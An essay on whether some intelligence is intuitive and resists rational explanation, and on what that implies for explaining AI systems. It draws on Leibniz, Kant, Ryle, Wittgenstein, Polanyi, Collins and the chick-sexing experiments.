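# Whether some intelligence is inherently intuitive and non-rational, and what that implies for explaining AI systems

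## The question and the terms it needs

People often judge well without being able to say how they did it. Psychologists and philosophers call a judgment an intuition when it comes to mind without any steps of reasoning that the person is aware of. In deliberation, by contrast, a person reaches a judgment through steps that they hold in mind and can check. Some philosophers, and more recently some AI researchers, have inferred from the success of intuition that part of intelligence lies beyond rational explanation. If they are right, people who demand that AI systems explain every decision are sometimes asking for something nobody can supply.

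*The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, a much-read MIT Technology Review article from April 2017, contains one version of the inference (Knight, 2017). It describes an experimental Nvidia car that had learned to drive by watching a human driver. If the car one day hit a tree, its engineers might not be able to find out why. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at the University of Wyoming, told Knight that people's explanations of their own actions are probably incomplete and that the same could well be true of AI. He said it may be in the nature of intelligence that "only part of it is exposed to rational explanation", the rest being "instinctual, or subconscious, or inscrutable". Knight also spoke to the philosopher Daniel Dennett at Tufts University, who said that if a machine "can't do better than us at explaining what it's doing", "then don't trust it". Dennett was not answering Clune,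 but his advice points the other way.

The two men agree that people explain themselves badly. Clune takes this as a reason to expect no more of machines, while Dennett takes it as a reason to ask more of them. But Clune, in a hedged remark made in an interview, moves from what people can report about their own actions to what anyone can explain. Of his three adjectives, only "inscrutable" implies that nobody can explain the process. Biologists explain instincts, and a psychologist can observe a process that is subconscious in the person being studied.

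### Four senses of "non-rational"

Someone who calls a judgment non-rational may mean any of four things:

1. The judge cannot state the grounds of the judgment.
2. The judge did not deliberate.
3. The judgment is not responsive to reasons: it would stay the same if the evidence for it changed.
4. Nobody, however well equipped, could explain the judgment in terms a person can follow.

A made-up case shows how much these differ. A doctor on her evening round passes a man whose pulse, temperature and blood pressure are all normal. She feels sure that he is about to get worse and asks the nurse to check on him every fifteen minutes. When the nurse asks why, she can say only that he doesn't look right. She did not deliberate, and she cannot state her grounds.

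Suppose three things prompted her judgment: his breathing was a little fast and shallow, his lips were greyish, and he was answering in single words after chatting all morning. If he had been pink, talkative and breathing slowly, she would have walked on. Her judgment therefore responds to good reasons. A colleague could also explain it by showing her films of patients who differ only in their breathing, then only in their colour, and noting which films alarm her. The explanation would fit in one sentence that a first-year medical student could follow.

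The case proves only that this combination is possible. Another doctor might feel the same alarm about every patient who resembles one she once lost. We need experiments to find out whether real hunches are more like the first doctor's or the second's, because the feeling of certainty would be the same in both.

Other cases also fit one sense but not another. Someone who reasons step by step to a conclusion he would have reached whatever the evidence has deliberated and can state his grounds, but his judgment does not respond to reasons. A calculation of a billion steps may use only arithmetic, yet no person could follow it from start to finish. So a process can run entirely on stated rules even if no one can understand how it reached its result.

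The doctor has tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that shows in what someone does but that they cannot fully state. The term goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has put into words, rules or formulas that another person can use. In the example, the colleague turns some of the doctor's tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge without her having to explain any of it.

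### Causes, justifications, and who supplies them

"Explanation", like "non-rational", is ambiguous. A causal explanation describes what produced a judgment. A justification gives reasons why the judgment is right or permissible, whether or not those reasons produced it. People who ask a doctor or a machine to explain a judgment often want both, without noticing that they have asked two questions.

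Knight's article gives the example of Deep Patient, which a group at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built in 2015. The program learned to predict disease from the records of about 700,000 people. It did surprisingly well even with schizophrenia, which is notoriously hard for physicians to predict, and Joel Dudley, who led the group, could not explain how. Knight wrote that such a tool should ideally give doctors its rationale, to reassure them that the prediction is accurate and to justify, say, a change in someone's drugs.

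One rationale might not both explain a prediction and justify a prescription. If the program had picked up on which clinic a patient's records came from, because that clinic sees many people in the early stages of psychosis, that would be a complete causal explanation. The prediction might even be fairly accurate, but no doctor could justify a new prescription by citing the clinic. A psychiatrist might instead examine the patient and find ample grounds for the prescription, none of which appears in the records. Those grounds would justify the prescription but wouldn't explain how the program made its prediction, which is Dudley's puzzle. A hospital can also compare the program's predictions with what later happened to the patients. Doctors would then learn how often to believe the program, but not how it works or which drug to give.

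It also matters who gives the account. The doctor could say almost nothing about why she was alarmed, but her colleague explained it well. Worse, people can sincerely give a false account of why they judged or acted as they did. Psychologists call this confabulation, and the person doing it usually can't tell the false account from the truth.

Researchers have sometimes learned a great deal about how a machine works even though it could not describe its own workings. In 2015, researchers at Google took a program that recognised objects in photographs and ran it roughly in reverse, so that it generated pictures of those objects. Its pictures of dumbbells included a human arm, which showed that the program relied partly on the arm to recognise dumbbells. This is a causal explanation of the program's judgment, but it also counts against that judgment, since a dumbbell lying on the floor is still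 a dumbbell.

This changes how to read both Dennett's warning and Clune's doubt. Dennett also told Knight that people who rely on these systems should understand as well as possible how and why the systems give their answers. Engineers with instruments could provide that understanding without the machine's own testimony, which is what Dennett's "don't trust it" is about.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a decision produced afterwards, either by the decider or by a separate method. It is faithful if it matches what produced the decision. By 2017, Carlos Guestrin's group at the University of Washington had developed a method for producing such explanations. If a system classified an e-mail as coming from a terrorist, the method could highlight keywords in the message. As Knight pointed out, such explanations always simplify and may omit something vital. Omitting a cause is a different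 error from naming a wrong one, but a reader who sees only the highlighted words can't detect either.

### Leibniz, Pascal and Bergson

The idea that someone can know a thing well without being able to explain it is much older than computers. Leibniz's 1684 essay *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth, and Ideas* sorts knowledge into grades. Knowledge of a thing is clear if it is enough to recognise the thing, and obscure if it is not, as when I remember a flower too poorly to pick it out when I next see it. Clear knowledge is distinct if I can also list the marks that identify the thing, as an assayer can list the marks and tests that separate gold from everything else. It is *confused* if I cannot list them. ("Confused" here means something like "run together", not muddled.) Leibniz gives colours and smells as examples of confused knowledge. He also mentions painters, who correctly judge what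 is well or badly done but, when asked for a reason, often reply only that the work they dislike lacks "something, I know not what".

So the painter's judgment is clear but confused, and so is the doctor's. Leibniz leaves room for an explanation of such judgments, since the marks may well exist even though the judge cannot list them. He says that the concepts of colours are composite and that analysis can resolve them, "for they certainly have their causes". Near the end of the essay, he says that when we see a colour we are really perceiving shapes and motions, so many and so tiny that the mind can't attend to each one. He compares this to seeing green in a fine mixture of yellow and blue powder. On this view, the painter lacks an account because there is too much detail for him to take in, and an observer who could take in more of it might supply one.

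Leibniz makes the step from "it has causes" to "it can be analysed" sound stronger than it is. A judgment may have causes but no analysis short enough for a person to use. He also says that we cannot explain red to a blind man, which seems to conflict with the claim that red is analysable. According to Puryear's *Was Leibniz Confused about Confusion?*, Leibniz's physicalism about colours commits him to the view that a physical theory can give us a distinct idea of a colour we have never seen, and some commentators find that he frequently denies this. One way to ease the tension is to distinguish understanding a colour from being able to recognise it. A blind physicist can learn what red is and why people see it, yet still be unable to sort red cloth from green. Similarly, we could understand an explanation of the doctor's judgment without acquiring her skill.

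His assayer is instructive as well. The man can list heaviness and colour among the marks of gold, but he cannot list the marks by which he recognises heaviness or yellow. Leibniz calls such knowledge distinct but inadequate, and he was not sure that human beings have any perfectly adequate knowledge, though he thought that our knowledge of numbers comes close. If so, even an expert who explains himself fully by ordinary standards is relying, one level down, on recognitions that he can't explain. The difference between the assayer and the painter is then one of degree. (Leibniz does use the word "intuitive" in the essay, but for the opposite end of his scale: knowledge in which the mind holds every component of a notion at once.)

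Blaise Pascal had made a stronger claim a generation earlier. In the *Pensées*, he wrote that the principles of mathematics are remote from ordinary use but so plain that anyone who pays them the slightest attention sees them fully. He thought the principles in matters of intuition lie open to everyone, but are so delicate and numerous that people feel them rather than see them. The mind works on them "tacitly, naturally and without art". Leibniz says that painters are often unable to give a reason, whereas Pascal says that nobody can put this process into words and that trying to demonstrate such things rigorously would be useless.

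Even so, Pascal treats intuition as responsive to reasons. He thinks there are principles and that missing one leads to error. A page later he speaks well of rules, comparing people who judge a work by a rule to the only person in the room with a watch.

The French philosopher Bergson presents the strongest of these views in *An Introduction to Metaphysics* (1903). He defines intuition as a kind of sympathy by which one enters into an object and coincides with what is "unique in it and consequently inexpressible". He argues that analysis expresses a thing in terms of elements it shares with other things, so it leaves out whatever is unique to that thing. No number of further descriptions can supply what is missing, just as photographs of a town, taken from every possible angle, never add up to the town.

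Even if all of this is true, it has little bearing on the doctor's case. Bergson wants possession of the thing itself, and his main example is a person's experience of their own life flowing through time. Explaining the doctor's judgment is a much smaller task, which only requires identifying the features of the patient that made the difference. Other patients share those features, and she could hardly have learned to respond to them otherwise. A description may therefore identify them accurately even though it falls short of what Bergson wants.

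### What a neural network is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. It consists of layers of simple units. In a network that classifies pictures, each unit in the first layer takes in numbers such as the brightness of a pixel, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. Later layers do the same until the last one produces an output such as "dog". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2018) describes how such a network is trained. People first label many images "cat" or "dog". The training program runs the images through the network, compares each output with the label, and works backwards through the layers, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This method is called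 back-propagation, and after enough rounds the network can label pictures about as accurately as a person. Its makers can print out every weight and still not know why the network labelled a given picture "dog", because a single weight usually means nothing by itself. Its effect depends on thousands of others, and the same weight may play a part in handling dogs, cats and lampposts. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (Nautilus, 2016), the layers between input and output often show no pattern that a person can interpret. Tommi Jaakkola of MIT told Knight that one might understand a very small network, but not one with thousands of units in each of hundreds of layers.

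Such a system is opaque, meaning that its users or makers cannot follow its route from input to output. The word can mislead, since nothing is hidden. A network is a computer program, and according to Nautilus, we can know everything about what it is doing and still discern very little. *Nobody knows how AI works* (2024), an item in Knight's old magazine, described a partly different puzzle: why a language model that has practised mathematics in English can, after seeing some French literature, do mathematics in French. Not knowing why training produces an ability is a different problem from not knowing what produced a particular answer. Interpretability research, which tries to find out what a network's internal states represent and do, works mainly on the second problem.

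The four senses give different results for a picture classifier. It cannot state its grounds, because it can only output labels. It does not deliberate either, because it runs its layers in sequence without reviewing the steps. It does respond to evidence, since it gives different pictures different labels, but not always to the right evidence. In 2015, Clune's own group showed that certain images could make a network detect objects that weren't there by exploiting the low-level patterns it relied on. The remaining question is whether anyone could explain the classifier's judgments in terms a person can follow.

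Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, expected the answer to be no. He told Nature, in a 2016 article republished by Scientific American, that understanding these systems is like meeting aliens whose eyes have receptors for a fourth primary colour, and that their explaining things to us will at some point be "like explaining Shakespeare to a dog". The alien comparison repeats the case of Leibniz's blind man, and it is the weaker of the two because biologists have worked out a good deal about birds with four types of colour receptor without being able to see what the birds see. The dog is a harder case because it can't follow any account, however good. Whether people are in the dog's position with a large network depends on whether the network's judgments have an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, which an analogy can't establish.

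## Why thinking cannot consist only of following stated rules

A doctor who works by the book still does things that no book tells him how to do, as does a colleague who can't say why a patient worries her. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of an instruction manual. To follow it, a person has to know what a screw and a screwdriver are and how to use the screwdriver, and that takes skill. If every skill consisted of following instructions, following these instructions would take a further set, and so on without end. Nobody could start, so people must be able to use some skills without instructions.

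Philosophers call this a regress argument because each rule would need another rule to guide its use. Kant applied it to classifying cases, Lewis Carroll to drawing conclusions, Gilbert Ryle to acting intelligently, and Ludwig Wittgenstein to knowing what a rule requires.

### Kant on applying a rule

Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), distinguishes understanding, which is the capacity for rules, from judgment, which is the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule. His argument runs as follows:

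1. A rule is useful only to someone who can tell whether the case at hand falls under it.
2. General instructions for telling this would be another rule.
3. To use that other rule, someone would again have to tell whether the case falls under it.

So thinking takes more than rules, however many there are. Kant says this is why a physician, a judge or a statesman may know many fine rules, and even teach them well, yet stumble when he applies them.

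Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to call a doctor when a patient is breathing fast. A nurse has to decide what counts as fast. The hospital can add that fast means more than 24 breaths a minute, but then she has to decide what counts as a breath, and whether to include a sigh. Extra rules can't remove the need for judgment, but they can replace a hard judgment with a far easier one that people seldom disagree about. Most nurses who watch the same patient's chest for a minute will count about the same number of breaths.

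Kant goes further than his argument allows when he concludes that judgment is a talent people can practice but not be taught. The regress shows only that teaching someone more rules can't supply judgment. Kant himself says that examples sharpen judgment, and that a physician may make mistakes because he has had too little training through examples and practice.

### Carroll's Tortoise, and how a computer gets past him

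Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, was also a logician at Oxford. In 1895 he published a short comic dialogue in the journal *Mind*. It drew no response in his lifetime, according to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles: Introduction* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017). Philosophers of logic now consider it a classic.

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept the conclusion. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this, provided that Achilles writes it down as a further premise, and then asks why he must accept the conclusion now. The same exchange keeps repeating, and some months later Achilles is still writing down premises, with a thousand and one steps so far by the Tortoise's count.

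The rule at issue is modus ponens: from "if p, then q" and "p", infer "q". Here is a plainer example, with the rule added as a premise three times:

- A: If it is Tuesday, the library is closed.
- B: It is Tuesday.
- C: If A and B are true, the library is closed.
- D: If A, B and C are true, the library is closed.
- E: If A, B, C and D are true, the library is closed.
- Z: The library is closed.

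In symbols, C is ((p → q) ∧ p) → q, which is true whatever p and q stand for. The same holds for D and E, so none of these premises adds information, and Z already followed from A and B alone. Each new premise also has the form "if all this is true, then Z", so deriving Z from it takes another use of modus ponens, the step the Tortoise refuses to take.

Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* states the usual and correct lesson that a logical system needs rules of inference as well as axioms. But a written rule of inference is only another sentence until someone uses it to draw a conclusion.

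A computer program can use it. Suppose that a program stores A and B, and that it also contains a routine: find a stored sentence of the form "if X, then Y", check whether X is in the store too, and if it is, add Y. When the program runs, "the library is closed" appears in the store. If the programmer had left out the routine and typed in C as another stored sentence, nothing would have happened, and typing in D and E wouldn't have helped. The routine works because the processor executes it. It breaks down into small instructions such as "compare these two numbers" and "if they are equal, jump to that line". The processor doesn't look up how to compare two numbers. Its circuits produce one voltage when the inputs match and another when they differ. (Some processors first translate an instruction into smaller stored ones, but those end in circuits too.)

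### Ryle on acting intelligently

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argued against the common view that an action is intelligent only because the person first thinks about how to do it. He called this view the intellectualist legend.

1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider a proposition about how to act, and consider it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly. They may think of the wrong maxim, or of the right one without seeing how it applies.
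3. By the first premise, then, they must already have considered another proposition, about how to consider this one, and another before that.

If thinking consisted only of following stated rules, no intelligent act could ever begin, just as nobody could borrow money if nobody had any to lend. Ryle also describes a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all on demand but still plays stupidly. Ryle retells Carroll's puzzle to make the same point, with a dull pupil in place of the Tortoise. In his view, knowing a rule of inference means being able to apply it, and the pupil has only learned sentences about it.

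Ryle still considers skill rational, because he thinks reasoning is only one kind of rational behaviour. It takes intelligence to make or see a joke, but nobody argues himself into laughing. He also holds that principles govern skilled performance and that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons for it. Aristotle extracted the principles of reasoning from people who already reasoned well, as Mrs Beeton extracted the principles of cooking from people who already cooked well. Ryle also distinguishes skill from blind habit. A trainer can drill a circus seal to do complicated tricks, but a soldier who learns to read maps also learns to catch his own mistakes.

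Near the end, however, Ryle says that experts in fields such as mathematics and tactics "cannot tell us what they know", which sounds like a contradiction. He probably means that hearing the principles of a skill doesn't give someone the skill, as the chess example suggests. An expert's principles could then explain a skill well even if they are a poor way to teach it.

### Wittgenstein on what a rule requires

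Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, examines the idea that a rule, once understood, leaves nothing to decide. On that view, Ryle's pupil hasn't really understood the rule. Wittgenstein imagines another pupil, who has learned to write out a series by adding two. The pupil gets everything right up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way as before. The teacher can explain what "the same way" meant, but the pupil may misinterpret the explanation too.

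If people had to interpret a rule before they could follow it, the interpretation would be more words, which they would also have to interpret, and so on. Wittgenstein concludes that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they do when they follow the rule or break it. Someone who is adding two and writes 1002 after 1000 can cite the rule and perhaps defend that reading of it, but the justifications soon run out, and all that is left is that people who have learned to add two continue this way.

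Justification ends here, but a psychologist could still give a causal explanation of why nearly everyone writes 1002, by studying how children learn arithmetic and what happens in their brains. The answer also isn't arbitrary, since 1004 is a mistake that any competent teacher will correct.

The philosopher Peter Winch drew a broader conclusion from Carroll's dialogue. Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* reports his view that no number of explicit precepts can fully capture a human activity. He and Ryle agree if he means that nobody learns the activity just by being told the precepts. He may instead mean that no set of precepts could correctly describe what the participants do, but the dialogue doesn't support that claim, because premise C describes the missing step exactly.

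### Fodor's little man

Ryle anticipated that an intellectualist might say people who reason without having been taught the rules know them "implicitly". He considered this reply an evasion, and said that someone with such hidden knowledge might still use it foolishly.

Fodor's *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968) defends explaining people's behaviour by their tacit knowledge, an approach Ryle had dismissed. Stich and Nichols call the paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of such explanations. Fodor asks the reader to imagine a little man in the head who keeps a library. When someone wants to tie their shoes, the little man fetches the volume on shoe-tying, reads an instruction such as "take the left free end of the shoelace in the left hand", and pushes a button. His subordinates do the simpler jobs. One is a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces,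 whose own workers search the incoming signals for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers.

The obvious objection is that the little man now needs explaining. Fodor answers that the explanation lies in the instructions, and that the little man merely stands in for mechanisms that psychologists haven't yet identified. Fodor admits that he knows of no correct theory of those mechanisms. His answer can stop the regress if each subordinate has a simpler job than his superior, down to jobs as simple as comparing two numbers, but not if the worker who looks for shoelaces has to be as clever as the whole person.

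Fodor also concedes to Ryle that there can't be one set of instructions for speaking Latin and another for speaking it well, because the person who speaks it well is doing the same thing better. Separate sets would lead to a version of Ryle's regress. Ryle had likewise said that acting intelligently means doing one thing in a certain manner, just as a dancer doesn't add movements to be graceful.

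It is harder to know when Fodor's kind of explanation is true. A falling stone conforms to an equation without containing it, and a person's behaviour might likewise fit a set of instructions that are nowhere in the person's head. Researchers can't use the regress argument to tell whether someone tying a shoe is following internal instructions or only behaving in a way that fits them, so they have to look for evidence of what is inside the head.

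### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

For decades most philosophers accepted Ryle's view that knowing how to do something differs in kind from knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged it in 2001. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* gives a simplified version of their claim, in which Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". Part of their case is grammatical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows an answer to a question. "Knows how to ride" looks like the same construction, so it should also mean knowing an answer. Critics reply that English may be a poor guide. French speakers say Marie "sait nager", literally "knows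 to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowledge.

Intellectualists answer the regress by denying that people must consider a proposition before they can act on it. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room shows that they know the knob opens the door just by turning it, without putting anything into words. Ryle's argument therefore does not refute every form of intellectualism, though some scholars think he meant to refute only the version in which people consult a proposition first.

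A newer version of the argument doesn't assume that people consult rules before acting. A driver who knows twenty maxims may apply a relevant one or an irrelevant one, and applying the right one seems to take know-how even if the driver does it without thinking. If that know-how is more knowledge of facts, the driver has to apply those facts well too. Stanley later held that automatic mechanisms end this regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that this can't yield an adequate intellectualist account of skilful action. The driver's case shows the difficulty, because picking the right maxim is a large part of driving well. However, Stanley fairly objects that if using a fact always takes further know-how, Ryle needs to explain why using know-how doesn't take still more.

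The "practical mode of presentation" has drawn the most criticism. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, gets into the pool and sinks. Stanley and Williamson would say that he knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it in the practical way. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that "the practical way" is just another name for know-how. Stanley has also argued that the beginner has learned only how he could swim after training, not how he could swim in his present physical state. But suppose a skilled swimmer loses her memory and then watches a recording of herself swimming the day before. She would learn how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still sink.

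Carlotta Pavese's proposal is the most helpful, in part because it makes the notion less mysterious. She compares a practical way of representing a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into operations the system can already perform. On her account, someone who represents a task practically is thereby able to do it. Her theory is still intellectualist, since it counts know-how as knowledge of a proposition, but it rests on basic abilities, and Ryle would have had little reason to object to that part. The debate remains unsettled. Navarro (2021) reports in *Knowing how to* that the 2001 proposal was highly contested and that both sides went on to develop rival theories.

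### How far the argument reaches

However the dispute over know-how is resolved, the regress proves that any process of thought includes some steps the thinker takes without consulting a statement of them. It doesn't prove that any step is impossible to state. Somebody else may be able to write down each of these steps, and the thinker could then consult what they wrote, but she would have to take some other step without consulting a statement of it.

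The library program shows that the weaker claim can be true while the stronger one is false. Its processor compares numbers without using a description of how to do so, but the engineers who designed the circuit can describe it completely. The step also responds to evidence, since the routine adds nothing to the store if B is changed to "It is Wednesday". The additions and multiplications inside a neural network are just as easy to describe, so the regress gives no reason to think that a network is inscrutable.

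One example can't show that the steps people take without consulting a rule are equally easy to describe, or that they respond to good evidence. The argument also doesn't establish how large those steps are. A processor's basic steps are tiny, but a doctor may take in a patient's whole appearance at a glance. Michael Polanyi and, later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus asked how much of that anyone can put into words.

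The regress does limit explanations, because the person receiving one also has to take some steps without instructions. A colleague explaining to a medical student why the doctor is alarmed can stop at "his lips are greyish", since the student can see that without a rule. If the student were colour-blind, the colleague would have to go on, perhaps to the reading on an oxygen monitor.

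## Tacit knowledge and how much of it can be put into words

The regress argument doesn't settle how much people do without consulting a statement of how to do it. Michael Polanyi thought they do a great deal this way. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a friend's face among a thousand but usually can't say how.

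*Tacit knowledge* (2020), an essay on a philosophy blog, points out that this defines the tacit by what it is not, so the definition depends on what counts as telling. An observer may be able to describe a skill that its owner can't, as the doctor's colleague did, or a description may be accurate but not help a beginner. Polanyi's examples include both cases, and he doesn't always distinguish them.

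### Attending from the cues to the thing

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, attributes the difficulty of putting knowledge into words to the way people divide their attention. Someone who uses a stick to feel his way in the dark at first notices jerks against his palm. With practice he stops noticing them and feels the tip of the stick touching things. He still relies on the jerks, but his attention is on the objects ahead. Polanyi calls the person's awareness of the objects focal and the awareness of the jerks subsidiary.

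People rely on some cues that they cannot experience directly, such as the contraction of their eye muscles. They can see other cues, such as the surroundings that normally help to keep an object's apparent size steady. Anyone can test this by looking at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and moving the finger back and forth. The finger seems to swell as it approaches because the paper hides its surroundings.

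Attending to the cues that a performance relies on can disrupt it. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may freeze, and a word soon loses its meaning if someone repeats it while listening to its sound. In a 1962 paper, Polanyi used this to explain why people can't tell what they know. They can say what they are attending to, but they are uncertain or ignorant of what they rely on to attend to it.

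This makes it hard for the pianist to observe his own playing, but a teacher sitting beside him can watch his fingers without stopping the music. Polanyi cites a similar case, in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they couldn't say which syllables they were. The experimenters could, because they had chosen them. Polanyi concedes part of this in the 1962 paper, reproduced on the website *The Competitiveness of Nations*, where he says that people can make their knowledge less tacit by switching their attention to the particulars.

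In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowledge that is tacit only until somebody asks the right question from knowledge that disappears when its owner tries to spell it out, as the pianist's does. They add that the general law at work can be stated even in the second case. Their proof is about a computer memory design, so it supports the claim about people only by analogy. Two of the four authors are affiliated with the company that sells the design.

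### A rule the rider can't use

Polanyi says in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that skilled people succeed by observing rules "which are not known as such to the person following them" (quoted in *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). His best-known example is the cyclist, who keeps her balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she does it.

A physicist can say how. When a bicycle leans to the left, gravity tends to tip it further. If the rider steers left, the turn tends to push the bicycle back upright, and the push is stronger the faster she is going and the tighter she turns. The two effects balance when

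tan θ = v² / (g r)

where θ is the angle of lean, v the speed, r the radius of the turn and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For small angles, tan θ is almost equal to θ, so the radius has to be proportional to v²/θ. That is the rule Polanyi gives. A rider who is leaning by five degrees at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed she needs a radius of about 7 metres, which helps to explain why people steer so much more when they ride slowly.

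A child who memorises the formula for balancing a bicycle will still fall off, because she can't measure her lean, work out a radius and turn the handlebars to match in time. Polanyi is right that a rider can't use such knowledge unless she knows it tacitly. But the formula still explains why she steers into a fall, and an engineer could use it to design a machine that balances a bicycle. A description can therefore explain a skill without being enough to teach it. Someone who asks why an AI system made a decision usually wants an explanation, and doesn't need to be able to make the decision the same way.

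Polanyi concludes more broadly that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because even someone who has learned a driving manual by heart must still match its words to the pedals. This is close to the regress argument and has the same limit, since someone else may be able to describe what the driver does.

### Collins's three kinds, and the laser that wouldn't work

In a Polanyi Society (2011) symposium, the physician Stephen Henry noted that Polanyi rarely wrote "tacit knowledge". He preferred "tacit knowing", a process, and Henry thinks the more popular term encourages the misconception that Polanyi believed in some mystical kind of knowledge. The symposium was about a book by the sociologist Harry Collins, who asks a more practical question: which tacit knowledge could people make explicit, and what stops them? He distinguishes three kinds:

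- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't stated, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise that others lack it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as the cyclist's does. Scientists could in principle describe it, even if the description wouldn't help a learner.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the knowledge of how to speak a language as its speakers do. Collins thinks nobody knows how to make this kind explicit.

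Collins started with relational knowledge. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he was looking for a thesis topic at the University of Essex in 1970 when he came across a group trying to copy a new type of laser, the TEA laser. He used the case in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) to study how knowledge travels between scientists. In a later summary, quoted on a web page titled *Collins*, he says that nobody managed to build the laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had talked to someone, and talking to a "middle man" who had never built one didn't help.

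Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe one detail the written sources left out. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Scientists working from the circuit diagram naturally put this heavy object on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode, and the laser didn't work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. The laser needs a very fast pulse, and a long lead slows the pulse because it has more inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current more.

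A scientist could copy the frame without knowing any of this, and some probably did. But once people understood the problem, they could state the missing knowledge in one sentence, "Keep that lead short." Collins agrees that relational knowledge can become explicit, but he expects more of it to appear as long as scientists try new things. So a laboratory may always contain some tacit knowledge, even if each piece eventually becomes explicit.

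A story from industry suggests that bodily skill can also be put into words. In 1985, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita couldn't get their experimental bread-making machine to knead properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She could describe this movement easily, but the team needed another year of trials to make a machine that reproduced it.

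Collective knowledge is harder to put into words. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute with a greeting. Repeating the movements of a salute produces another salute. A person who used exactly the same greeting for a friend, a judge and a widow at a funeral would seem to be joking, hostile or mad. Collins may well be right that nobody could write out everything people know about greeting each other. But he infers this partly from the fact that nobody knows how to do it, which could change.

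Collective knowledge can also spread without anyone putting it into words. Children learn to greet people mostly by being around others who do. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, write idiomatic English although no programmer gave them a full set of rules for it. Collins and Thorne themselves say that such networks come much closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human societies.

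### Teaching chick-sexing in a minute

Psychologists can test Polanyi's claim that students learn to identify diseases, rocks and animals in practical classes because this knowledge "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures". Sorting newly hatched chicks by sex is a skill of this type. Egg producers want to keep only the females, but outward differences don't appear until about a month after hatching. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent and spends about half a second looking at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals can sort a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

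Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) reports that chicken sexers claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. A sexer quoted in the paper says of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel", a remark repeated in The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*.

In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to put the skill into words. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in 18 photographs. They compared the circled regions and saw that the bead bulged in males and was flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed that this was a reliable sign.

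They next asked 36 students and staff at two universities, who knew nothing about chick-sexing, to judge the sex of the chicks in the photographs. The volunteers knew that half the chicks were male, so guessing would get about 50% right. Those at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet that told them where to look, described male beads as round "like a ball or watermelon" and female ones as pointed or flattish, and included small drawings of each. The volunteers at Buffalo got no instructions. Everyone then judged the same photographs again in a different order, and nobody received feedback. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, also judged the photographs.

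| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who got no instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | none |

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the novices learned from the sheet much of what the professionals were using, rather than a separate method that also worked.

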